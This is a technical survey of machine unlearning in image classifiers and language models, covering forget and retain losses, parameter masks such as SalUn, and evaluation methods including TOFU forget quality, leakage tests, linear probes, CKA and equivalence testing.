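# Parameter selection, activation separation and gradient projection in machine unlearning, and how they combine

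## What does it mean to remove information from a trained network?

Machine unlearning modifies a trained neural network so that it loses what it learned from a chosen part of its training data and keeps the rest. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Researchers have since applied unlearning to image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Results from one kind of network may not hold for the other.

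A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A small image classifier has millions of them, and a large language model has billions or more. An input passes through the network layer by layer. Each layer combines the values it receives with its own weights to compute a new vector of values, called the layer's activation for that input. The last layer outputs one score, called a logit, for each possible class or next token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

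A loss function measures the error of the output as a single number. Classifiers and language models mostly use the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer y for the input x. It is near zero when the network is confidently right, and it has no upper limit as that probability goes to zero. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training consists of many small steps against the gradient:

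θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the vector of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. This procedure doesn't store the contribution of each picture or document separately. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority, states that each item's contribution to the model is diffuse and that methods for tracing it are still being researched.

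### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

An unlearning problem splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else and on which performance should stay the same. Researchers usually judge success by comparison with the retrained model, which the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone.

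Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so the comparison is between distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a procedure whose results have the same distribution as retrained models. Approximate unlearning allows a gap up to some tolerance, either in the weights or in the outputs. One common way to state the tolerance comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. For every set S of possible models,

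Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

Exact unlearning does not always require full retraining. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes SISA, a scheme that divides the training data into shards and confines each item's influence to its own shard, so deleting an item requires retraining only the affected part. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues point out in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (2024) that in the worst case such schemes take as much computation as full retraining, and that their special architectures may be less accurate. Methods that edit a trained network in place are nearly always approximate.

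A model retrained without the forget set may still classify some of it correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture labelled "chair". A network can fit that label only by memorising it, so a model retrained without the picture would not reproduce it. If the removed picture is instead an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the retrained model will probably still recognise it, because it has seen plenty of other cats. A model that gets every forget-set picture wrong may therefore be further from the retrained model than one that gets most of them right.

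Some researchers dispute the use of a retrained model as the reference for unlearning. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes "fake unlearning", in which even a retrained model includes a forget-set example's label in its conformal prediction set, the list of labels it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. This is a serious defect if the goal is to put the information out of reach, but no defect if the goal is to undo the effect of someone's data.

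### Why anyone wants this, and why retraining is rarely the answer

Privacy law was the original motive for removing information from trained networks. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reported in February 2026 that this is among the most frequently exercised rights under the regulation. The right can extend beyond the dataset to the model. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), when a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, national authorities may even order the model's erasure. They may consider remedies such as retraining when judging whether erasure is proportionate.

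Copyright is a newer motive for removing information. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI. It held that a language model's memorisation of song lyrics is itself an act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). OpenAI has appealed (Music Week, *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*). The same court reached a similar result against the music generator Suno in July 2026, though the High Court of England and Wales had taken a different approach to what counts as a copy (Mondaq, *GEMA v. Suno*).

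Third, safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems, whatever documents it came from. More routine uses include removing the effects of training data that turns out to be outdated, mislabelled or poisoned.

Retraining would satisfy most of these demands, and CNIL calls it the most effective technique available. But the developer would have to pay for the whole training run again and would need the original data, which it may no longer have. Requests arrive one at a time, and the GDPR allows a month to answer, or three months in complex cases. CNIL treats cost as one factor in whether a provider must comply. In one of its examples, a public figure requests erasure from a language-model provider for which retraining would be very expensive, and the provider may in principle refuse. CNIL adds that if unlearning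 techniques improve, providers will have to grant some requests they can refuse today.

### One example, one class or a body of knowledge

How much information must be removed varies widely across these motives. A deletion request may concern a single record. Experiments on image classifiers often remove a whole class, so the forget set might be every picture of a truck. Unlike a record or a class, hazardous knowledge has no clear boundary.

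Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for two problems they consider distinct. "Untraining" undoes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, while "unlearning" in their stricter sense removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, including its traces in data outside the forget set. The reference for unlearning therefore becomes a model trained without any instance of the concept. The two problems usually differ for language models, but they are the same if the forget set contains every instance, which is why class removal is a convenient test case.

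Yoon and colleagues would go further and reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified dataset. They observe that a request to forget Stephen King could cover biographical facts, the novels, quotations or discussion of film adaptations, and that choosing among these is a policy decision. Even when a request is well defined, the forget set can be unknown. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests that a language model stop reproducing a song or book. The person asking cannot know which passages, quotations and near-duplicates in the training corpus support the behaviour. Forget sets that the researchers assembled by obvious means, such as matching exact strings, often suppressed it only weakly. The choice of data also affected what else the unlearning damaged.

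### The standard objective

Most approximate methods carry on training the finished model for a short while with a new loss:

L(θ) = L_f(θ) + λ L_r(θ)

The forget loss L_f makes the network forget, the retain loss L_r preserves the rest of what it learned, and the positive number λ sets their relative weight. The retain loss is commonly the ordinary cross-entropy on retain-set examples, but it can instead penalise any departure from the original model's output probabilities on those examples.

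Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. It reverses the sign of the cross-entropy, so that each step makes the correct answer less likely:

L_f(θ) = average over the forget set of log p(y|x)

The idea is that if descending the loss put the information in, climbing it should take the information out. Random labelling keeps the usual sign and changes the target. For each forget-set example the designer draws a wrong label ỹ at random and trains the model towards it:

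L_f(θ) = average over the forget set of −log p(ỹ|x)

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used this loss in experiments on image classifiers. A similar loss for language models trains them to answer "I don't know".

### Why plain gradient ascent damages the rest of the model

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, unlike random labelling, whose loss has a lower bound and whose gradient fades as the model approaches it. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where p is the vector of output probabilities and e_y has a one for the correct answer and zeros elsewhere. In ordinary training, p approaches e_y and the gradient vanishes. In gradient ascent, the probability of the correct answer goes to zero while some wrong answer j takes over, so the gradient approaches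 e_j − e_y. This vector has length √2, so the gradient stays large even after the model has forgotten the example.

A linear classifier shows how gradient ascent on the forget set affects the retain set. Suppose the score of class l for input x is the inner product w_l · x. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) shows that once the model has stopped predicting l for a forget-set example x, the gradient for w_l is approximately x. Each further step still subtracts about ηx from w_l, where η is the learning rate. This changes the score of class l for any other input x′ by about −η x · x′, unless x′ is orthogonal to x.

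Zhang and colleagues call the outcome in language models "catastrophic collapse". They ran gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 5% of the authors as the forget set. The model's general performance soon fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Its resemblance to the retrained model on the forget set improved briefly, then also collapsed. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the retain loss exploded within tens of steps.

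*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if ascent drives the logits of a standard multilayer network to infinity while the activations entering the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must grow without limit. If those activations are unbounded, the gradients grow without limit instead. The proof covers only ascent without a retain loss, but in the paper's experiments the weights still grew excessively when a retain loss was added. *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, by contrast, describes the retain term as holding the model at a stationary point, though one at the edge of the cliff.

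Zhang and colleagues' own remedy changes the forget loss so that the ascent gradient is multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability and β is a positive constant. The factor starts at one and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so examples that the model has already forgotten contribute almost nothing to the update. This slows the collapse considerably, but a forget step can still change shared weights.

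Entanglement is the degree to which forget-set and retain-set knowledge depend on the same weights and activation directions. Bomb-making instructions, for example, are entangled with ordinary chemistry. A small step −η g_f against the forget gradient g_f changes the retain loss by about −η g_f · g_r, where g_r is the retain gradient. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the retain loss rises. This loss of performance on what the model should have kept is called collateral damage.

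### Removal and suppression

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information, or may still hold it without outputting it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, classifies methods by whether their designers intend to remove information or suppress it. Removal-intended methods change the weights, typically by gradient ascent, to erase the information. Suppression-intended methods aim only to keep the model from outputting it, and can act on the prompt, the activations or the output scores. The survey describes suppression as the more pragmatic aim because complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

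A method intended to remove information may not do so, however. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent as suppression because it makes particular answers less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model will match the retrained one. They classify methods that distort activations as "obfuscation", which makes a model unreliable on chosen inputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods on the lowest of three levels. The middle level is a weakening of the internal representation, and the highest is true forgetting, which would withstand an attacker with full access to the weights. The evidence that Yoon and colleagues collect supports this low rating. Paraphrased questions, a little further training and even storing the weights at lower numerical precision have all brought back supposedly forgotten content.

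Whether suppression is enough depends on why the information is being removed. CNIL accepts output filters if retraining would be disproportionate and users cannot bypass the filters. For weapons knowledge, suppression that no attacker could undo would work as well as removal. It would help a rights holder less if the memorised copy inside the model is already an infringement, as the Munich court held in the OpenAI case.

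### Where a designer can intervene

The update rule leaves a designer three things to choose:

θ ← θ − η m ⊙ [P ∇L_f(θ) + λ ∇L_r(θ)]

The mask m is a vector of ones and zeros that multiplies the update entry by entry (written ⊙), so only the weights marked with a one can change. Parameter selection is the choice of this mask. Habbati and colleagues stress that a mask leaves the loss function unchanged. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of weights and the unlearning algorithm as separate components that a designer can combine freely.

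The forget and retain losses can depend on activations as well as outputs. In activation separation, the forget loss pushes the forget set's activations away from their old values or from the retain set's activations, while the retain loss holds the retain set's activations in place. The operator P changes the direction of the forgetting step. In orthogonal gradient projection, P removes every component of the forget gradient that lies along retain-set gradients, so that, to first order, the product g_f · g_r becomes zero. Plain gradient ascent sets every entry of m to one, P to the identity and λ to zero.

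## How is it tested whether information has been removed?

Nobody can tell by inspecting a network's weights whether it still holds a piece of information, so researchers test for it indirectly. Most tests use only the model's outputs. Others examine its activations, or train it a little further and measure how fast the lost knowledge comes back. Output tests take little compute and work on any model, but they can make suppressed information appear to have been removed.

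### Forget accuracy and retain accuracy

Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model still classifies correctly, and retain accuracy is the same for the retain set. The target for forget accuracy is the retrained model's score. That score is 0% when the forget set is a whole class, but high when the set is a sample of ordinary pictures, like the correctly labelled cat discussed earlier.

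For this reason, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the absolute gap between the forget accuracies of the unlearned and retrained models as its main measure. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also compares the two models' full output probabilities using a symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike accuracy, the divergence shows when two models misclassify the same pictures with quite different probabilities.

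Forget accuracy means little without retain accuracy. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested UNSIR, a method that trains a classifier on noise designed to maximise its error on the forgotten class. Forget accuracy fell to 0%, but retain accuracy fell from 98% to 28%, so the classifier also lost most of its ability to recognise the other classes. Even good scores on both measures don't show that the information is gone, because accuracy depends only on the top-ranked label. A model could keep everything it learned about trucks and still score 0% on them by ranking another label higher.

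### Membership inference

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, so the simplest attack labels every example above a confidence threshold a member. A stronger attack corrects for some examples being easy for any model. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) divides the probability that the model gives to the true label by the average from four models trained without the forget set, and uses the logarithm of that ratio as the score.

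After perfect unlearning, the attack should separate forget-set examples from unseen ones no better than chance, with an accuracy of 50% or an AUC of 0.5. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. A chance-level result shows only that this attack failed. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* notes that no set of empirical attacks can certify that nothing leaks.

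Many studies report only the percentage of the forget set that the attack labels as members, and treat lower as better. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that this percentage is hard to interpret once the attack crosses chance level. An example is as easy to pick out when the model is unusually unsure about it as when the model is unusually sure. In Yong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the score was 26.3% for a retrained model but 4.9% and 4.2% for two unlearning methods. Both methods beat retraining if lower is better, but they overshot if the target is to match the retrained model.

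### Forget quality on TOFU

Language models have no fixed list of classes, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that still makes it practical to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. A researcher fine-tunes a language model on all 4,000 pairs and then unlearns 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can learn about them only from fine-tuning, so producing the retrained model only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors.

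The benchmark scores each question q by a truth ratio:

R = [average over wrong answers â of P(â|q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the wrong answers are five altered versions of it, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer a. The exponent stops long answers from scoring low merely for being long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A low ratio means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones.

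Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. Some papers report its base-10 logarithm instead. The test finds D, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. Model utility is a separate score, the harmonic mean of several measures of performance on the remaining authors, on real authors and on general facts. A harmonic mean drops close to zero if any one of its parts does, so high scores in one area cannot offset a collapse in another.

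In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that forget quality depends heavily on which wording is used as the correct answer. When they ran gradient ascent on the data for two authors, the logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. Scoring with the original answers instead of paraphrases lowered the result to −31.05. A value of −5.03 is still a clear failure on the benchmark, so the score was misleading only in suggesting an improvement. Their alternative uses no fixed wording and estimates the symmetric KL divergence from 100 sampled answers per question. By that measure, many methods left the model further from the retrained model than it had been before unlearning.

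Forget quality also depends on the size of the forget set. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

forget quality ≈ 2 exp(−n D²)

where n is the number of forget-set questions. Take a gap of D = 0.2. With two forgotten authors and 40 questions, forget quality is about 0.40, which looks like a pass. With twenty authors and 400 questions, the same gap gives about 0.0000002. A high score on the smallest split may therefore mean only that 40 questions were too few to reveal a difference.

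### High forget quality beside high leakage

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compares six methods on TOFU. All six start from the same fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model from Meta. Microsoft announced the study in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026.

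Four of the methods change the weights. Zhang and colleagues proposed NPO, a damped form of gradient ascent, and SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. AltPO also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers, while RMU pushes forget-set activations away from their old values. The other two methods change the prompt instead: SPUL adds trained vectors to it, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer.

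A second language model then repeatedly rewrote the questions to draw out the forgotten answers, and a third scored how much of the correct answer each reply contained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leakage rate is the share of replies that scored above 0.2.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Leakage rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |
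| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |

All four weight-changing methods leaked nearly as often as the model that had unlearned nothing. Small numbers of questions can't explain the high forget quality of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, which stayed above 0.94 with 400 questions. Their truth ratios resembled the retrained model's, but rewording a question could still elicit the answer.

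The leakage rates rest on thinner evidence, since they come from 40 questions about two authors. One annotator checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven; the judge had counted two false answers as leaks and missed one true answer. Gupta and colleagues also give no leakage rate for a retrained model, which matters because some answers can be guessed. For example, one question asks for the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti, and the answer is Kuwait City. But guessing cannot explain every leak. After NPO, the model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. Easily guessed facts should also leak from every model, yet the leakage scores of different methods on the same questions were nearly uncorrelated (between −0.02 and 0.29).

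Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 replies. This count is based on word overlap with the correct answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

Gupta and colleagues left SPUL and ICUL out of the leakage test because their forget quality collapsed as the forget set grew. Much of that collapse comes from the forget quality formula. The gap D, estimated from the p-values with the approximation above, shrank from about 0.20 with two authors in the forget set to 0.12 with twenty for ICUL, and from about 0.22 to 0.14 for SPUL. Both methods were closer to the retrained model on the largest forget set than on the smallest, even though their scores fell by a factor of more than sixty.

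### WMDP and MMLU

A model retrained without the hazardous data is rarely available for comparison, so the usual test for removing hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Researchers look for WMDP accuracy to fall towards the level of guessing without a fall in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Yoon and colleagues point out that this measures whether a capability has been suppressed, not whether the model is equivalent to a retrained one.

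*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises multiple-choice accuracy as too narrow and open to spurious correlations. A model may stop picking the right letter but still retain the fact. Researchers at Anthropic instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct text was still the most probable on most questions that the original model had got right, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

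MMLU averages over so many subjects that serious damage to one, such as virology, barely changes the average score. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore adds questions about facts close to the forgotten ones, which unlearning is most likely to damage because they are entangled with what is being removed.

### Linear probes and prototype recovery

A classifier's last layer usually multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W to produce the logits. In ResNet-18, the image classifier in many unlearning experiments, h has 512 entries, while CIFAR-10 has only ten logits, so Wz = 0 for at least 502 independent directions z. Yong and colleagues use this to prove that two models can have the same outputs but different activations. Adding such a z to the activation of every forget-set example in a retrained model changes no output, since W(h + z) =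 Wh, but it marks the forget set in a way that anyone with access to the activations can detect.

A linear probe tests whether information remains in a network's activations after unlearning. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations for a set of labelled examples, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from them. If the probe can identify the forgotten class, the activations still distinguish that class from the others, even if the model's own last layer no longer predicts it.

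Prototype recovery needs fewer labelled examples. Habbati and colleagues average the activations of five pictures from the forgotten class to find its centre, then count how many other pictures of the class lie nearer to that centre than to the centres of other classes. If many do, the class still forms a compact group, and an attacker could find it with a few examples.

Both tests can succeed even on a model that never saw the class. For example, a network trained on cars and aeroplanes learns to detect wheels and metal surfaces, which also help to distinguish trucks. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) probed retrained models in six settings across three image datasets and found accuracies on the forgotten classes from 30% to 85%. In one setting, the probe was more accurate on the retrained model than on the original. A probe accuracy of 70% on an unlearned model could therefore mean almost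 complete removal or almost none, depending on the same probe's accuracy on a retrained model.

If a linear probe fails to recover the information, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode.

### Layer-by-layer similarity

Researchers use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activations of two networks at a given layer. It can't compare them entry by entry, because two networks trained from different starting weights may store the same feature in different neurons. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations for the same n examples, one row per example, with each column's average subtracted. Then

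CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of examples' activations, which measures how similarly the layer represents them. The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these matrices, treated as vectors. It equals one when the activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

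Habbati and colleagues compare each unlearned model with the original, layer by layer, to locate where unlearning changed the network. Yong and colleagues compare it with retrained models to check whether unlearning changed the network as retraining would have. In their ResNet-18 models, the early layers were no help in checking this, because even the original model's early layers had a similarity score (CKA) of about 0.9 with those of a retrained model. Only the layer before the output showed clear differences between the methods. A low CKA can also reflect damage rather than removal, since UNSIR, which ruined its classifier, had the lowest score.

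### Outputs that match retraining and activations that don't

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong et al., June 2026) applied nearly all of these measures to the same models, so it is the best available check on how far the measures agree. It used seven methods to remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and trained ten reference models without that class. Four of the methods had near-perfect accuracy scores and also went through a relearning test. These were SCRUB, which trains the model to agree with the original model on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set; Amnesiac, which trains the model on wrong labels; SSD, which shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data; and POUR-D, which reshapes the activations directly.

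| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Membership score | Linear probe on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models, forget set | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 81.1% | 98.2% | 0.580 | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 26.3% | 45.1% | 0.800 | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 40.2% | 46.0% | 0.517 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 4.2% | 74.7% | 0.087 | not reached |
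| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 4.9% | 70.2% | 0.603 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 11.0% | 70.2% | 0.630 | 15–16 |

All four methods look like retraining when judged by accuracy alone. But on the forget set, none comes close to matching retrained models as well as those models match one another (a CKA of 0.80), and SCRUB and Amnesiac score lower than the model did before unlearning.

Retrained models also differ among themselves. To account for this, Yong and colleagues resampled their ten reference models 10,000 times and counted how often each unlearned model fell outside the references' range. On forget-set CKA, the models from all seven methods fell outside it every time. An eleventh retrained model, held back as a check, did so in 0.09% of cases. Yong and colleagues consider a model outside the range inconsistent with retraining, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof that the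 information has been removed.

The retain set also showed a mismatch when each method's average shift in activations since before unlearning was compared with the shift that retraining would have produced. On the forget set, the two shifts pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine of 0.93 for SCRUB. On the retain set, SCRUB's cosine was −0.28, against 0.54 for the held-back retrained model. In a related calculation, SCRUB's retain-set shift was more than four times too large. The mismatch did not show in SCRUB's retain accuracy, which was 99%.

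The measures also give conflicting results. SCRUB is almost identical to retraining under the linear probe but far from it under CKA. Both results can hold because the probe tests whether one class can be picked out, while CKA compares the whole arrangement of examples. The claim that outputs match holds only for accuracy, since the membership scores of these methods were not close to the retrained model's 26.3%.

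The same pattern appeared on two harder datasets, with a larger network and with a vision transformer, although these tests had only one retrained model for comparison. All the experiments removed a whole class from an image classifier, so none tested language models or the removal of individual records.

### Relearning tests

If unlearning has only hidden the information, a little further training may bring it back much faster than a model could learn it afresh. *Learning with Unlearning* tests this by training the unlearned model for five passes over the forget set at a low learning rate and recording forget accuracy after each pass. It then trains the retrained model in the same way and compares the two curves. The comparison is needed because any model will learn a class it is trained on, so a rise in forget accuracy alone would not show that the information had remained.

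This is a special case of a wider problem described in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Many tests add new information to the model, which makes it impossible to tell what was there before. A cleaner design trains the model on some of the forgotten material and tests it on the rest, with test facts that can't be inferred from the training facts. For image classes, the equivalent is to train on a few pictures and test on others.

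Yong and colleagues did this with five pictures and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on new pictures of the forgotten class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes. SSD needed 25 to 35, and POUR-D needed 15 or 16 in the two of its three runs that succeeded. SCRUB needed only four or five, but by then its accuracy on every other class was zero. A model can get this result by assigning every picture to the forgotten class, so the fast recovery shows fragility more than surviving knowledge. Amnesiac never recovered within the allotted training, but the linear probe could still pick out its forgotten class in 75% of cases, so slow relearning does not guarantee that the information is gone.

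### Reference points

The retrained model's score is the level that complete removal would reach, and the score of an untrained network with random weights is the level reached when nothing has been learned. Habbati and colleagues used both for prototype recovery. On CIFAR-10, retrained models scored 41.5% and untrained networks 25.5%, so some of the "recovery" reflects only colour and texture. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred narrower classes, retrained models scored 25.5% and untrained networks 22.4%. When a test hardly separates a well-trained network from an untrained one, a low score is weak evidence of removal.

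The retrained model is an imperfect standard too. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* gives three reasons: the retain set may contain information correlated with the forget set, the result depends on one particular training recipe, and other models trained on the retain set would be equally valid. Training several reference models accounts for chance variation but not for the correlated information. On CIFAR-10, Yong and colleagues trained ten models in just under one hour on a single data-centre GPU. For large language models, training several is practical only when the forget set belongs to a late fine-tuning stage, as in TOFU.

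### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Claims that two methods work equally well are common in unlearning research, and they often rest on a test that found no significant difference. The usual t-test assumes that the true difference is zero and rejects this hypothesis if it would make the data very unlikely. Failure to reject it can mean that the methods are equal, or that the measurements were too few or too noisy to tell them apart. The forget quality metric has the same flaw, because a high p-value from a difference test counts as success.

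The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. With d̄ as the average measured difference and SE as its standard error, the procedure computes

t₁ = (d̄ + δ) / SE and t₂ = (d̄ − δ) / SE

The first statistic tests the hypothesis that the true difference is −δ or lower, and the second that it is +δ or higher. The methods count as equivalent only if both hypotheses are rejected. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −δ and +δ. Noisy data widen the interval and make equivalence harder to show.

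Habbati and colleagues used TOST to compare different masks, with a margin of five percentage points. They chose this margin in advance because a single method's results on CIFAR-10 already varied by three or four points between training runs. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, two masks differed by 1.2 points in prototype recovery. The difference was not significant, but the TOST p-value was 0.08, so the masks were not shown to be equivalent either, which a t-test alone would not have revealed. That p-value implies an interval from roughly −5.7 to +3.3 points. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about forty classes, rather than the ten they had, to settle the question. With the less noisy linear probe, the same two masks differed by 0.4 points and were clearly equivalent.

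An equivalence result holds only for the chosen measure and margin. For example, passing a test with a five-point margin does not rule out a two-point difference.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve unlearning methods for language models into three families. They describe research on these methods as fragmented and say it is largely unclear how to evaluate them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds that no standard framework reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting, so comparisons across methods are inconsistent. Even with agreed measures, a comparison can mislead if some methods were given a better chance than others.

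Compute is the simplest thing to equalise when comparing methods. More training steps allow both more forgetting and more recovery of performance on the retain set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* reports each method's running time as a fraction of the time for full retraining. Maini and colleagues require that computation grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set. A stricter design can isolate one component of a method. Habbati and colleagues varied only the mask and kept the starting model, loss, learning rate, number of epochs and data the same.

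Tuning effort is harder to control and can decide the result. Yong and colleagues ran SCRUB on CIFAR-100 with identical settings on two networks. It reduced forget accuracy to 0.4% on ResNet-18 but only to 68% on the larger ResNet-50. The 68% may reflect a weakness of the method or settings that didn't suit the network, and telling which would require a new search for settings. Each method should get a search of the same size, and the data used to choose the settings should be separate from the data used for the final scores.

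The amount of retain data matters because ordinary training on it repairs collateral damage. A method with access to the whole retain set will usually appear to cause less damage than one with only a small sample or none, even if its forgetting step causes more.

Forgetting more tends to damage the model more, so a comparison of methods needs to hold one of the two fixed. Almost any method will look harmless if it stops early. Researchers often merge forgetting and damage into a single score, which hides the trade-off. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 image classes, Yong and colleagues combined retain accuracy and forgetting in a harmonic mean. SCRUB scored 76 and POUR-D scored 77, but SCRUB still recognised 26.5% of the forgotten class and had lost no retain accuracy, while POUR-D recognised 0.4% and had lost almost twelve points. A useful comparison would tune both methods to the same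 forget accuracy and report how much retain accuracy each lost, or limit the loss of retain accuracy and report how much each forgot.

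## How do methods choose which parameters to update?

A selection rule scores the parts of a network and converts the scores into the mask m in the update rule. Designers hope that a small part of the network holds most of what the model learned from the forget set, so that changing only that part will do less damage to what the model should retain. The evidence is disputed. In image classifiers, Habbati and colleagues found that random masks worked about as well as masks based on scores.

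### Gradient saliency

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, is a widely used rule for image classifiers. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, score each weight by the size of its forget-loss gradient and let only the highest-scoring weights change:

m_i = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, otherwise m_i = 0

They compute this gradient once, at the original model's weights, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the forget set. Negating the loss, as gradient ascent does, would give the same mask because the mask depends only on the gradient's absolute values. They set the threshold γ at the median of these values, so half of the weights can change.

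Fan and colleagues usually pair the mask with random labelling and a retain loss, so they choose weights by their effect on the correct label and then train those weights towards an incorrect label.

Computing the mask takes little time because it needs only one pass over the forget set. In an experiment that removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, SalUn took 2.66 minutes, random labelling without a mask took 2.64, and full retraining took 43.3. Freezing half of the weights saved no time, because the update computes the whole gradient before multiplying it by the mask. When the SalUn paper replaced the hard cut-off with a softer threshold, the average gap from the retrained model over four measures rose from 1.15 to 2.19 percentage points.

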